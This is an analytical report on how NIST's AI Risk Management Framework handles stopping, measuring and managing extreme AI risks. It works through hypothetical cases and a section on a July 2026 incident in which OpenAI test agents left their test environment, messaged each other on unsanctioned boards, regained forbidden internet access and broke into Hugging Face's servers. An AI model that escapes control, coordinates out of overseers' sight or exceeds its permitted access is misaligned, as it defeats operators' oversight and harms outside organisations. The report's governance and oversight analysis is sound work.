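The stopping provision is the only entry that both gives a ground for stopping and clearly applies it to development. MANAGE 1.3 is the furthest from requiring a stop. It lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a high-priority risk, with no exception for very large harms. Stopping would be a form of avoiding. Transferring usually means insurance or a contract, which would shift the financial cost of a blackout to another company but wouldn't protect anyone from the blackout itself.

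MEASURE 2.6 is stricter than the provision in one respect. The provision allows work to continue unless the system presents an unacceptable risk, so in practice somebody has to make the case for stopping. MEASURE 2.6 describes a system to be deployed as "demonstrated to be safe", with a residual risk that does not exceed the tolerance, so the developer has to make the case for going ahead. The difference matters most when nobody knows the probability, since neither side may be able to prove its case. An honest team could not record that model A met MEASURE 2.6, but it could keep developing the model and could also leave that subcategory out.

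The Playbook entry for MANAGE 2.4 lists five circumstances in which deactivation may be necessary. One of them, that adequate mitigation is "beyond the organization's capacity", could help with extreme risk because it depends on what the developer can do, regardless of how much risk it would like to accept. But NIST introduces the list with "When negative impacts do arise", which for a blackout would be after the power had failed. Another circumstance, an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time, is better suited to extreme risk, though it still assumes that monitoring gives some warning.

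### What "catastrophic" would have to mean

NIST does not define "catastrophic" in the framework. Other documents do, or at least give examples, and they differ a great deal:

| Source | What counts as catastrophic | Model A's blackout, 100,000 deaths | System B's accident, four deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | No definition | Yes, in any ordinary sense | Unclear |
| FAA guidance on aircraft systems | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Yes | Yes |
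| NIST's 2012 security guide | "Severe or catastrophic" effects, such as loss of life | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large enough, but the cause also matters | No |

A team cannot use the scale in NIST's older security guide to interpret the stopping provision. The guide puts severe and catastrophic effects in the same category, but the provision's examples only make sense if a reader can tell the two apart.

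SB 53, a 2025 California law for developers of the most advanced AI models, has the most precise definition of the four. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale in the table in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it could carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime, such as murder, if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

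Model A could fall outside this definition even though its blackout would kill 2,000 times the threshold number of people. The definition would clearly cover an attack on the grid that the model carried out by itself. But if human attackers directed the model at each step, they would be overseeing it, and the harm would be hard to fit under any of the three headings. Because the definition is limited to a single incident, it also leaves out harms that build up across many small events, which Barrett and colleagues count among their warning signs. SB 53 does not order a developer to stop when it finds a catastrophic risk, so using its definition for the stopping provision would give the definition an effect the legislature did not give it.

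The choice of definition matters just as much for system B, which has an even chance each year of killing four people. Under the FAA's definition, a catastrophic risk is present and the maker should stop now. Under SB 53's, four deaths are too few to be catastrophic, so the maker would have to look at NIST's other two examples. Severe harm is not yet occurring, and whether it is "imminent" depends on whether an even chance within a year counts. Many engineers would say it does not. On that reading, the maker could keep selling the machinery until the first accident without contradicting any of NIST's examples. That is a bad result, and a reason to set the threshold for "catastrophic" low or read "imminent" broadly.

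A low threshold for calling a failure catastrophic would also cause problems. Software that steers cars or doses medicines can kill two people in one failure. If its makers had to stop whenever such a failure was possible, the provision would rule out systems that save many more lives than they take. The FAA's low threshold works only because the agency allows catastrophic failures that are extremely improbable.

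### What "present" would have to mean

NIST does not attach a probability to catastrophic risk, so whether development should stop depends on what "present" means. NIST cannot have meant the word in its plainest sense, that the probability of the harm is above zero, because it opens section 1.2.3 by warning that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. That standard would stop development of nearly every general-purpose model, and of the control software for a dam.

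On a stricter reading, a catastrophic risk would be "present" only once somebody had demonstrated the danger, for instance by using the model to black out a simulated grid. This would give developers a reason not to test for dangers, because a company that never ran the simulation would have no catastrophic risk "present", while a more careful competitor that ran it and found the danger would have to stop. This reading also treats a missing measurement as a sign of low risk, which NIST cautions against in section 1.2.1.

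The most workable sense of "present" lies between these two. A risk is present if a reasonable developer could foresee how the harm might happen and cannot show that its probability is below a stated figure. SB 53's word "foreseeable" has the same advantage over "demonstrated", because a danger can be foreseeable even if the company has chosen not to investigate it.

The stated probability limit should fall as the possible harm rises, as it does in aviation. Model A's illustrative limit of 1 in a million per year for an event that kills 100,000 people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to 1 in 500 per year for an event that kills 50. If one limit defined "present" for every catastrophe, a developer would either have to stop over very unlikely accidents involving 50 people or be free to continue despite much too high a chance of 100,000 deaths.

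The word "present" also raises a question of timing. A model that cannot help anyone attack a power grid halfway through training may be able to by the end. Read strictly, the provision applies only once the ability has appeared. By then a dangerous model exists, and someone could steal or misuse it. A developer that wants to avoid this has to test the model at intervals during training, estimate when the ability might emerge, and stop before that point. NIST gives no advice on stopping because of a forecast, although the initial go/no-go decision on developing a system involves a kind of forecast.

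### The decision on model A

With the same estimates for model A as before, the outcome depends heavily on the reading:

| Reading | Decision | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Stop development and deployment | The size of the harm, as long as the risk counts as present |
| Tolerance, with a limit of 1 in a million | Stop | Every estimate except the very lowest is over the limit |
| Tolerance, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 applied to the best estimate | Continue | The best estimate is a tenth of the limit |
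| Tolerance, counting only the company's own losses | Continue | A $1 million expected loss against a $50 million profit |
| Illustration | No answer from the provision | The managers' weighing of risks and benefits under MANAGE 1.1 |

A company could adopt any of the three versions of the tolerance reading on the same evidence, so it can move from "stop" to "continue" by changing a policy document. The absolute reading does not have this weakness, but it depends on how a developer interprets the word "present". A developer that wanted to proceed could concede that catastrophic risk is unacceptable but argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance does not make it present.

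The absolute reading may also require more of the developer than the danger justifies. If model A can cause a blackout only after attackers get access to it, an unreleased copy on a secure server is much less dangerous than a public service, so stopping deployment would remove most of the risk. Development would still need to stop if the copy were easy to steal, or if more training would make it more useful to an attacker. The developer therefore needs separate risk estimates for the released and unreleased model. The framework does not mention this need.

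While development is halted, the company and its customers lose the model's benefits. The expected harm to weigh against those benefits is $100 million a year on the best estimate and about $3.4 billion a year on the average estimate. Only an extremely valuable product would justify going ahead at the higher figure. Uncertainty about the probability therefore strengthens the case for waiting, particularly if a few months of testing could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

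The best argument against stopping is that a rival may sell a model that is just as capable. Attackers would switch to it, so stopping would avoid only the danger that model A adds to what is already available. A developer that estimated this added danger under MAP 5.1, instead of the total, might find it close to zero. In that case, the public would lose the benefits of model A and gain little safety.

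NIST's stopping provision makes no exception for developers whose rivals are continuing, and there is good reason not to add a general one. If two developers may each continue because the other has, neither ever stops, and both can truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed little. Developers could also make this argument too early, since claiming that a rival will soon have a similar system takes much less evidence than claiming that a rival already sells one. A company that relied on the argument should at least have to show that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Even then, the total risk would remain unacceptable, and only an authority with power over both companies could do much to reduce it.

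### Restarting after a halt

NIST has since published more detailed advice on halting and restarting AI work, though for a different kind of trigger. It issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that can take actions by themselves.

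In their introduction to the October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA say that the practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance, and they name NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to incident response. They do not mention the AI RMF there. This is understandable, because incident responders need procedures and section 1.2.3, which contains the stopping provision, has none. But someone who reads the practices first would have no reason to look for that provision.

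The trigger is what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies also cover near misses, which caused no incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Like NIST's example of catastrophic risk, a near miss doesn't require harm to have occurred, but it does require an event that somebody can investigate, whereas a catastrophic risk can be present in a model without any such event.

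The definition also excludes much of the danger from model A. If an attacker induces an action, for example by planting instructions in text the agent reads, that action counts as instructed and is not the primary cause of a control incident. If people used model A to attack a power grid, the model would be following their instructions, so the practices would not apply to the attack as a control incident.

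The October practices break a halt into smaller steps than the provision does. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary, an organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, and cancel any passwords or other credentials the agents obtained. This is easier than halting all development, and a company is more likely to do it promptly because it costs less. But it could be too narrow if the fault lies in the model that all the agents share.

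Before restarting, the organisation should do the following:

- Rebuild from versions of the model, software and settings that it has verified.
- Fix or report any weaknesses the agent exploited.
- Confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.
- Check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
- Record the decision to restart and the residual risk it has accepted, and write a report on the incident.

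If the incident happened during training, the organisation should also avoid recovering in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time.

A team can act on these conditions much more easily than on "sufficiently managed". The replay is the most useful because it can fail, and an outsider can check the result. Passing it shows only that the controls stop an incident the organisation already knows about. Model A's developer would have no incident to replay, but it could rerun the attacks that succeeded in testing to see whether the new safeguards block them, though a different attack might still get through.

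According to the National Law Review summary, leaders should start or resume a training run only when they are satisfied with the risk, and one assessment can cover several runs. The agencies thus leave both the decision to restart and the risk limit to the organisation, much as the tolerance reading does. A shared assessment saves effort on routine work, but it is risky when each run produces a more capable model than the last, because the final model may be able to do things the assessors never considered.

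### Writing the provision into a company's rules

A company does not have to wait for NIST to clarify the provision. Model A's developer could adopt the absolute reading, make it precise enough to apply and remain within the text of version 1.0. Its rule might run as follows:

- A risk is catastrophic if one event, or a linked series of events, could kill more than 50 people outside the company.
- The risk is present if the developer can foresee a route to the event and the upper end of its probability estimate exceeds the limit for that number of deaths.
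- Release, new sales and training that adds capability all stop. Testing, security and work on safeguards continue.
- Existing customers have a fixed number of weeks to move to another system, unless an attack is under way.
- The company writes its conditions for restarting before testing begins, and someone whose pay does not depend on the release confirms that it has met them.

The rule uses SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths but not its list of causes, so it can cover attacks that people direct. The company would still need a separate rule for system B, whose accident is too small to be catastrophic but likely enough to justify stopping sales.

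Under this rule the developer has to stop work on model A, because the upper end of its range is 1 in 100 and the limit is 1 in a million. It can restart by reducing the probability, finding evidence that the upper end is too high, or both. Without new evidence, it would need four safeguards that each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, which few developers could demonstrate. If better testing showed that the probability was at most 1 in 10,000, two such safeguards would be enough.

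## Measuring and controlling an extreme risk while work continues

Suppose model A's developer meets its own conditions for restarting and prepares to release the model. It has better evidence, and two safeguards reduce the annual probability of the blackout from 1 in 10,000 to the limit of 1 in a million. The decision to release is sound only if the developer's claim about the safeguards is correct, so somebody has to keep testing that claim and act if it turns out to be wrong.

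The framework covers measuring and controlling an extreme risk under MEASURE and most of MANAGE. The Playbook's suggested actions are in NIST's *Measure* and the MANAGE entries. All of this text belongs to version 1.0, which no revision had replaced by early December 2026.

### Choosing what to measure

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation selects ways to measure the risks it found under MAP, "starting with the most significant", and documents those it will not or cannot measure. The order depends on the earlier ratings, so a developer that used the risk table in NIST's 2012 security guide to rate the blackout a low risk could measure it last and still satisfy MEASURE 1.1.

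The number of attacks remains the hardest part of the blackout risk to measure, and even after release the company will count only the attempts it notices. Red teams can estimate how often the safeguards stop an attacker, but real attackers may be more skilled or patient.

NIST suggests giving a justification for each risk that an organisation leaves unmeasured. The justification would show whether a developer had no way of estimating attacks or decided the testing was too expensive, a distinction missing from the outcome itself. But neither the outcome nor the Playbook attaches any consequence to an unmeasured risk, so the developer can record the gap and carry on. A better record would also include the number of attacks the developer assumed and the effect of getting it wrong. For example, if there are ten times as many attacks as assumed, model A's probability is 1 in 100,000, ten times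 the limit.

Under MEASURE 1.3, the assessors can be internal experts who did not build the system "and/or" independent outsiders, so a company may use only its own staff. The Playbook goes further and suggests checking whether testers have incentives to find risks, and enough standing and resources to do the job. NIST also notes there that measurements should go beyond averages to pockets of failure that could have severe consequences. This is good advice for model A, because a report that the safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attempts gives only an average, and the remaining 1 per cent matters much more if every successful attempt used the same trick.

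### Showing that model A is safe

MEASURE 2.6 leaves it to the developer to show that a system "to be deployed" is safe, within tolerance and able to fail safely. For model A, the first two mean showing that the safeguards together stop 99 per cent of attacks. If all 299 of a red team's attempts fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would succeed, provided the attempts resemble those of real attackers. That test is practical, but it may measure the wrong thing, because the developer's calculation assumes that 99 per cent of attackers fail, whereas a red team usually counts individual attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The annual probability of the blackout would then be about 1 in 16,000, or 63 times the limit.

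The developer would therefore need to test whole campaigns, and few companies could afford 299 red teams working for weeks each. The MEASURE 2.7 entry, on security and resilience, offers a more practical metric, "time-to-bypass", the time testers need to defeat a safeguard. It also suggests throttling, or limiting how fast someone can use a system. The two work well together. If testers typically need 5,000 tries to defeat a safeguard and the company suspends any account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker would need 250 accounts, and the company would have a fair chance of noticing.

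These figures cannot be converted into an annual probability, which makes another of NIST's suggestions difficult to follow. Under MEASURE 2.6, NIST suggests continually comparing safety results with the organisation's risk tolerance, and collecting statistics such as injuries, downtime and response times. System B's maker could do this easily because its accidents are frequent enough to count, but Model A's injury count would stay at zero until the blackout. Model A's developer therefore needs a second limit, based on something it can observe, such as that no red team should get through in less than four weeks.

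Other suggestions under MEASURE 2.6 suit model A better. They include running simulations before testing in real use, recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and working with domain experts, in this case grid engineers, to stress-test a system beyond its known limits.

"Fail safely" is easier to apply to system B, whose controller can stop the machinery when a sensor breaks, than to model A, which is most dangerous when it works well. The nearest equivalent for model A is to have it stop answering if the filter that screens its requests breaks down. The developer can check this by switching off the filter, a small case of what NIST calls chaos engineering, which means testing how a system responds to extreme conditions. This test does not show what happens when an attacker disguises a harmful request to get it past a working filter.

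### Tracking risks that have no metric

MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques. The outcome is that the organisation has "considered" ways to track them, so a company can achieve it without adopting any. The Playbook's suggestions include naming the people responsible for tracking these risks, involving people the system could affect, and offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Bug bounties are the most useful for model A because they attract people who will try things the developer's own staff would not.

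NIST also suggests determining the "rate of occurrence and severity level" of such risks when deciding whether to proceed with later versions of a system. Linking the tracking to the next version is valuable, since each version may be more capable than the last. But the procedure is for risks an organisation cannot measure, so it cannot determine their rate. Model A's developer, for example, has observed a rate of zero. It would do better to track warning signs, such as the model's score on the simulated grid, the number of blocked requests about substations and the time a red team needs. If a new version scores twice as high on the grid, that is a reason to delay, even if there have still been no blackouts.

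Under MEASURE 3.1, which covers unanticipated and emergent risks, NIST suggests comparing an AI system's risks with those of simpler models and with human performance. This would help the developer estimate how much danger model A adds. The developer could give one group of specialists the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare their results on the simulated grid. If the two groups did equally well, that would be some evidence that attackers gain little from model A.

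### Whether a company can transfer or accept the risk

MANAGE 1.2 covers the order in which an organisation treats its risks. In the Playbook entry, NIST suggests giving more oversight and resources to systems with lower risk tolerances. This is sensible when the tolerance reflects the possible harm. But if the organisation has simply chosen a permissive limit, that limit makes it less likely to reject the system and also lowers the system's priority for safeguard funding.

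Under MANAGE 1.3, an organisation can mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept a high-priority risk. For transfers, NIST suggests reviewing insurance policies and contracts (MANAGE 2.2). Suppose model A's developer buys $1 billion of insurance against the blackout. Even without the safeguards, the blackout has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, so the expected payout is only $100,000 a year and the premium could be small beside a $50 million profit. The policy would cover a thousandth of the $1 trillion loss to the public. Insurance therefore makes the release more attractive to the company but doesn't make the blackout less likely.

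An insurer could help indirectly, because with $1 billion at stake it might insist on inspecting the safeguards. A contract that makes the developer's customers liable is a weaker option, because most of the 50 companies that build on model A could not pay for a regional blackout either, and they know less than the developer about how to prevent one.

Accepting a risk means deciding to bear it without further treatment, but outsiders the company has not consulted would bear most of this one. Driving and flying also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, but authorities responsible to the public decide how much danger is acceptable when they set speed limits and certify aircraft. A manager's signature on a risk register does not replace that kind of public decision.

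NIST does not distinguish in MANAGE 1.3 between risks to the organisation and risks to others. A developer can make the distinction itself by transferring only the financial cost of a risk, and by accepting a risk to outsiders only when it is below the limit set for such risks. Above that limit, the developer would have to mitigate or avoid the risk.

### Who learns about the risk

Under MANAGE 1.4, an organisation documents the residual risks "to both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". For model A, the acquirers are the 50 companies, and the end users are the people who use their products. Residents of the region that would lose power are in neither group unless they are customers, although Part 1 of the framework acknowledges that residual risk affects them too.

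The definition of residual risk in MANAGE 1.4, "the sum of all unmitigated risks", is also awkward. Adding risks together is right for model A, which has many routes to the same disaster. But if "unmitigated" means untreated, the definition leaves out the 1 in a million chance that remains after the developer adds its safeguards, and the developer could report no residual risk.

In the Playbook, NIST suggests telling downstream organisations about known limitations, requirements for safe operation and warning labels, but does not extend this to a wider audience. Grid operators and emergency planners could make better use of the information than a bank could. A warning label might stop the bank from using model A carelessly, but that is not the main danger. Publishing everything could help attackers, so the developer might publish the size of the possible harm and the range of its probability,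 and share the test results only with operators and the authorities.

MANAGE 4.3 covers a wider group, "relevant AI actors, including affected communities", but it concerns incidents and errors. Under the two outcomes, the public would learn about model A only after something had gone wrong. The Playbook narrows this gap by including near misses, which it suggests recording in a database and, under MANAGE 4.1, sharing with organisations that run similar systems. Other organisations could therefore learn, before any harm occurred, that a red team had got past the safeguards or that the company had stopped a serious attack just in time. NIST does not suggest a deadline for sharing this information.

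### Unknown risks and switching off

Under MANAGE 2.3, an organisation that identifies a previously unknown risk follows procedures to "respond to and recover from" it. Recovery means little after 100,000 deaths, so this outcome is useful for extreme harm only when someone finds the danger early. Suppose a tester discovers that model A can also help to disrupt water treatment, a harm for which the developer has no limit or safeguard. The Playbook entry has suggestions for monitoring, response plans and decommissioning, but not for whether the model should stay in service while the team investigates. The developer has to decide that in advance, along with its conditions for restarting.

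MANAGE 2.4 covers how to deactivate a system and who is responsible for doing so. NIST suggests setting incident thresholds for deactivation and reviewing them regularly. Because deactivation after a blackout would come too late, model A's developer could base its thresholds on warning signs, for example by suspending the service after any confirmed bypass that involves a power grid.

### The July 2026 incident as a test of the text

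In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its involvement on 21 July. It said it had been testing its models' hacking ability internally, without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

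The incident was far smaller than a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. It is still a good test of the framework because the harm reached an outside organisation before any deployment. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents in an internal software service |
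| Late May | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the service and resumed testing, but agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
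| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, and the company begins stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 took part in the attack.

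Whether or not OpenAI was using the framework, its text can be compared with the events. For the research model, the wording of several outcomes would have excluded the test:

| Outcome | Scope in the text | Bearing on the test |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.4, monitoring behaviour | Systems "in production" | None |
| MEASURE 2.6, regular evaluation for safety risks | Risks found under MAP | Relevant if MAP had identified an escape from the test as a risk |
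| MEASURE 2.6, showing that a system is safe | Systems "to be deployed" | None |
| MEASURE 3.1, tracking unanticipated risks | No limit, but its examples concern deployed use | Relevant from May |
| MANAGE 1.4, documenting residual risk | Acquirers and end users | None, since Hugging Face was neither |
| MANAGE 2.3, responding to unknown risks | No limit | Relevant from late May |
| MANAGE 2.4, deactivating systems | No limit | Relevant from 5 July at the latest |
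| MANAGE 4.1, monitoring plans | "Post-deployment" | None |
| MANAGE 4.3, communicating incidents | No limit | Relevant from 5 July |

The strongest outcomes are mostly in the rows marked "None". NIST treats testing as a way to learn about a risk before deployment, and its introduction to MEASURE does not warn that a test can be dangerous. Agents running for days on real infrastructure were arguably deployed, but a company that wanted to leave those outcomes out could more easily defend the opposite reading.

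OpenAI's controls had a similar gap. According to a section heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI did not apply them to a model that was not a product.

The clause in MEASURE 2.6 about failing safely beyond a system's limits would have been especially relevant, but NIST's wording applies it only to a system to be deployed. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches, which is close to the opposite of failing safely.

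MANAGE 2.3 applied throughout but might have changed little, because it covers whether staff follow procedures and includes no test of whether the procedures worked. After the outage, OpenAI opened an incident, blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. A company could reasonably record that it had followed its procedures, even though agents regained internet access on the same day OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuild.

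Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or how significant it was, although another team had seen such activity in late May. In its Playbook, NIST suggests a shared database of near misses under MANAGE 4.3, and one of its questions under MEASURE 3.2 concerns a named person with authority to stop a system. Either might have connected the two observations, but only if the team in May had recognised what it saw as a near miss. OpenAI later found that forbidden communication between agents had increased during training, but it did so using monitoring it had improved in hindsight.

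The incident also shows a gap in MANAGE 4.3, which sets no deadlines. OpenAI promptly disclosed its role, a day after connecting its agents to the attack. But it detected the suspicious activity only eight days after the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. An obligation to tell those affected helps them little until the developer knows what its system has done.

Independent assessment came after the event. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging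 Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. MEASURE 1.3 describes regular assessments, which one review of a single week does not replace.

Model A's developer would face the same conflict between measurement and control. To find out whether the model can black out a simulated grid, the developer has to remove the safeguards it relies on to meet the limit of 1 in a million. The test environment's isolation then has to provide that protection instead.

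The developer could apply the outcomes for deployed systems to any test in which the model might reach outside systems. It would name someone with the authority to stop the run, rehearse stopping it, and set a limit for the test separate from the one for release. It could also leave monitoring on, since alerting staff need not prevent the model from showing what it can do. Some tests would take longer and cost more, and the developer might have to postpone a few until it could build a better enclosure.

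## Profiles and guidance that add what the text lacks

So far, model A's developer has had to invent its own limit, stopping rule and testing precautions. Version 1.0 of the framework, still current in early December 2026, allows for profiles, and several published documents now provide some of this guidance. A document is useful for extreme harm only if it names the harm, provides a scale for its size, sets a limit or specifies when to stop.

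### How a profile adds to the framework

A profile does not change the framework's wording. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) reprints GOVERN 1.3 and lists seven suggested actions beneath it. Each action has a number, such as GV-1.3-007, and tags for the risks it addresses. The Playbook's suggestions for GOVERN 1.3 still apply.

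Profiles let NIST give advice about one technology that would not apply to, for example, a warehouse scheduling system. This advice is optional, like the Playbook's. A profile also reflects its user's own risk tolerance, so a company with a high tolerance will carry it into its profile.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST wrote the profile because an October 2023 executive order from President Biden called for one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not by itself withdraw the profile.

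The profile has 212 suggested actions, spread over 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. NIST ties them to twelve risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities
- Confabulation, meaning false statements that a system presents with confidence
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content
- Data privacy
- Environmental impacts
- Harmful bias or homogenisation
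- Human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too heavily on a system
- Information integrity, which includes disinformation
- Information security
- Intellectual property
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content
- Value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts that come from other suppliers

The CBRN and information security risks bear most directly on extreme harm. Model A belongs under information security, which includes help with finding and exploiting software flaws. Homogenisation matters too, because many products built on one model can fail together. NIST tags 31 of the 212 actions as relevant to CBRN, but none of the 212 contains the word "catastrophic".

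In the CBRN entry, NIST warns that generative AI may in future make it easier for malicious people, particularly those without scientific training, to obtain such weapons or the knowledge to make them. The framework omits this danger. Specialised tools for designing molecules and organisms may add more to the risk than chatbots do. NIST recommends monitoring how AI tools could help with weapons planning and what data and equipment they can access. It does not estimate how many people such a weapon could kill.

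In the same entry, NIST reported that language models offered "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" for planning a biological attack, and that making a weapon would still take expertise, materials and facilities. It limited the finding to the best models at the time of the studies, which means 2024 at the latest. An assessor who applied it to a model built in 2026 would be relying on evidence about much weaker systems.

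NIST's treatment of uncertainty is a bigger limitation. NIST acknowledges that some risks of generative AI are unknown and that others are known but hard to estimate, yet it restricts the profile to risks with an existing evidence base, so "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems "are not considered". That rule makes the document easier to defend, but it excludes extreme harms because there is little evidence about them, which is also why they are hard to manage. It also fits poorly with the framework's warning that being unable to measure a risk does not make it low. NIST does not apply the rule strictly, since the CBRN entry begins with "In the future".

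The rule probably explains why none of the twelve risks covers a system that escapes its operator's control. The term "autonomous agents" appears once in the actions, in a list of security threats. NIST based the exclusion on the evidence available when it wrote the profile, and left room for later additions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of evidence NIST lacked in 2024, so an update could include this risk without changing the rule.

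### What the profile says about limits and stopping

The most useful actions for extreme harm come under GOVERN 1.3:

- GV-1.3-002 is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and to review them when deciding whether to release a system.
- GV-1.3-003 is to write a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and cyberattack capabilities before developing a highly capable model.
- GV-1.3-006 is to re-evaluate the organisation's risk tolerance to account for unacceptable risk.
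- GV-1.3-007 is to "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

NIST gives no numbers for the thresholds, so model A's developer would still have to choose its own limit. The timing in GV-1.3-003 does fill a gap, because the framework gives no advice on preparing for an ability that may appear halfway through training.

GV-1.3-006 repeats the stopping provision's examples of unacceptable risk, including significant impacts that are imminent and severe harms that are occurring, but changes "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording partly resolves the question of what "present" requires, because a harm that could occur does not have to be demonstrated first. But "large-scale" is vaguer than "catastrophic" and might include a leak of ten million email addresses.

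GV-1.3-006 also affects how to read the stopping provision. If an organisation's own tolerance decided which risks were unacceptable, revising that tolerance to account for unacceptable risks would be circular. The action makes sense only if some risks are unacceptable whatever the organisation's policy allows. This is good evidence for the absolute reading, but it is not conclusive, because NIST wrote the action 18 months after the framework and only for generative AI.

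GV-1.3-007 puts the stopping provision in a numbered list, so a team that works from checklists will now come across it. But the provision is only a plan to halt, which a company could write without deciding who can order the halt. As in MANAGE 1.1, the word "or" lets a company halt deployment without halting development.

Under MANAGE 1.3, the framework allows an organisation to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept any high-priority risk. For risks above the organisation's tolerance, NIST's suggestions in the profile include mitigating, transferring (for example, through insurance) and avoiding them, but leave out accepting them.

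Other parts of the profile address extreme harm less than their headings suggest. The profile lists no actions for two very important subcategories, MAP 1.5 on setting risk tolerance and MANAGE 1.1 on deciding whether to proceed. MAP 5.1, on likelihood and magnitude, has six actions. Three of them concern the origin of digital content or telling people that they are dealing with AI, and the only one that suggests ranking risks by likelihood and impact is about harms such as deepfakes. The working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later.

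The protection NIST suggests for employees is also limited. It covers whistleblowers who report a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer at model A's developer could show that the blackout is possible but not how likely it is, and the company could argue that the report is not well substantiated.

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) addresses deliberate misuse in more detail. It is separate voluntary guidance, not a profile, and is still a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that worked on advanced AI, released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Part of the guidance's legal basis was an executive order that Trump revoked days after the second draft appeared.

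Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, shows that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and that NIST was then processing the comments. A March 2026 note attached to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025. There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026, so a developer can borrow from the draft but should not cite it as settled NIST advice.

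The draft covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. NIST's definition includes models that could evade human control through deception. But the guidance is about people who deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and it excludes accidental harm. It would therefore cover an attack on the grid that used model A, but not accidents involving system B or agents that break out of a test without anyone directing them.

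For each way someone could misuse a model, NIST suggests writing a threat profile before training begins. For the blackout, it might run as follows:

- The actor is a criminal group with some knowledge of computer networks.
- The chain of tasks is to find a flaw in the grid's control software, get in, shut down several substations together and prevent the operators from restarting them.
- The model could help a great deal with finding the flaw, less with getting in, and perhaps not at all with the rest.
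- The harm is a long regional power failure that could kill 100,000 people.

This is a better starting point than the "expected use" in MAP 5.1, and breaking the attack into tasks shows where a safeguard would help most. The developer then estimates likelihood and impact, considering how many attackers there may be, what they want and what defences already exist.

NIST also specifies which likelihood to estimate, which MAP 5.1 leaves open. The draft concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do with existing models and other tools. This fits the developer's decision, but it can obscure the growth in total risk when many companies release models. If each new model makes a successful attack 10 per cent more likely than it was with the models already available, no single release looks alarming, yet after 24 releases the attack is almost ten times as likely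 as at the start. A developer can guard against this by also recording the total risk.

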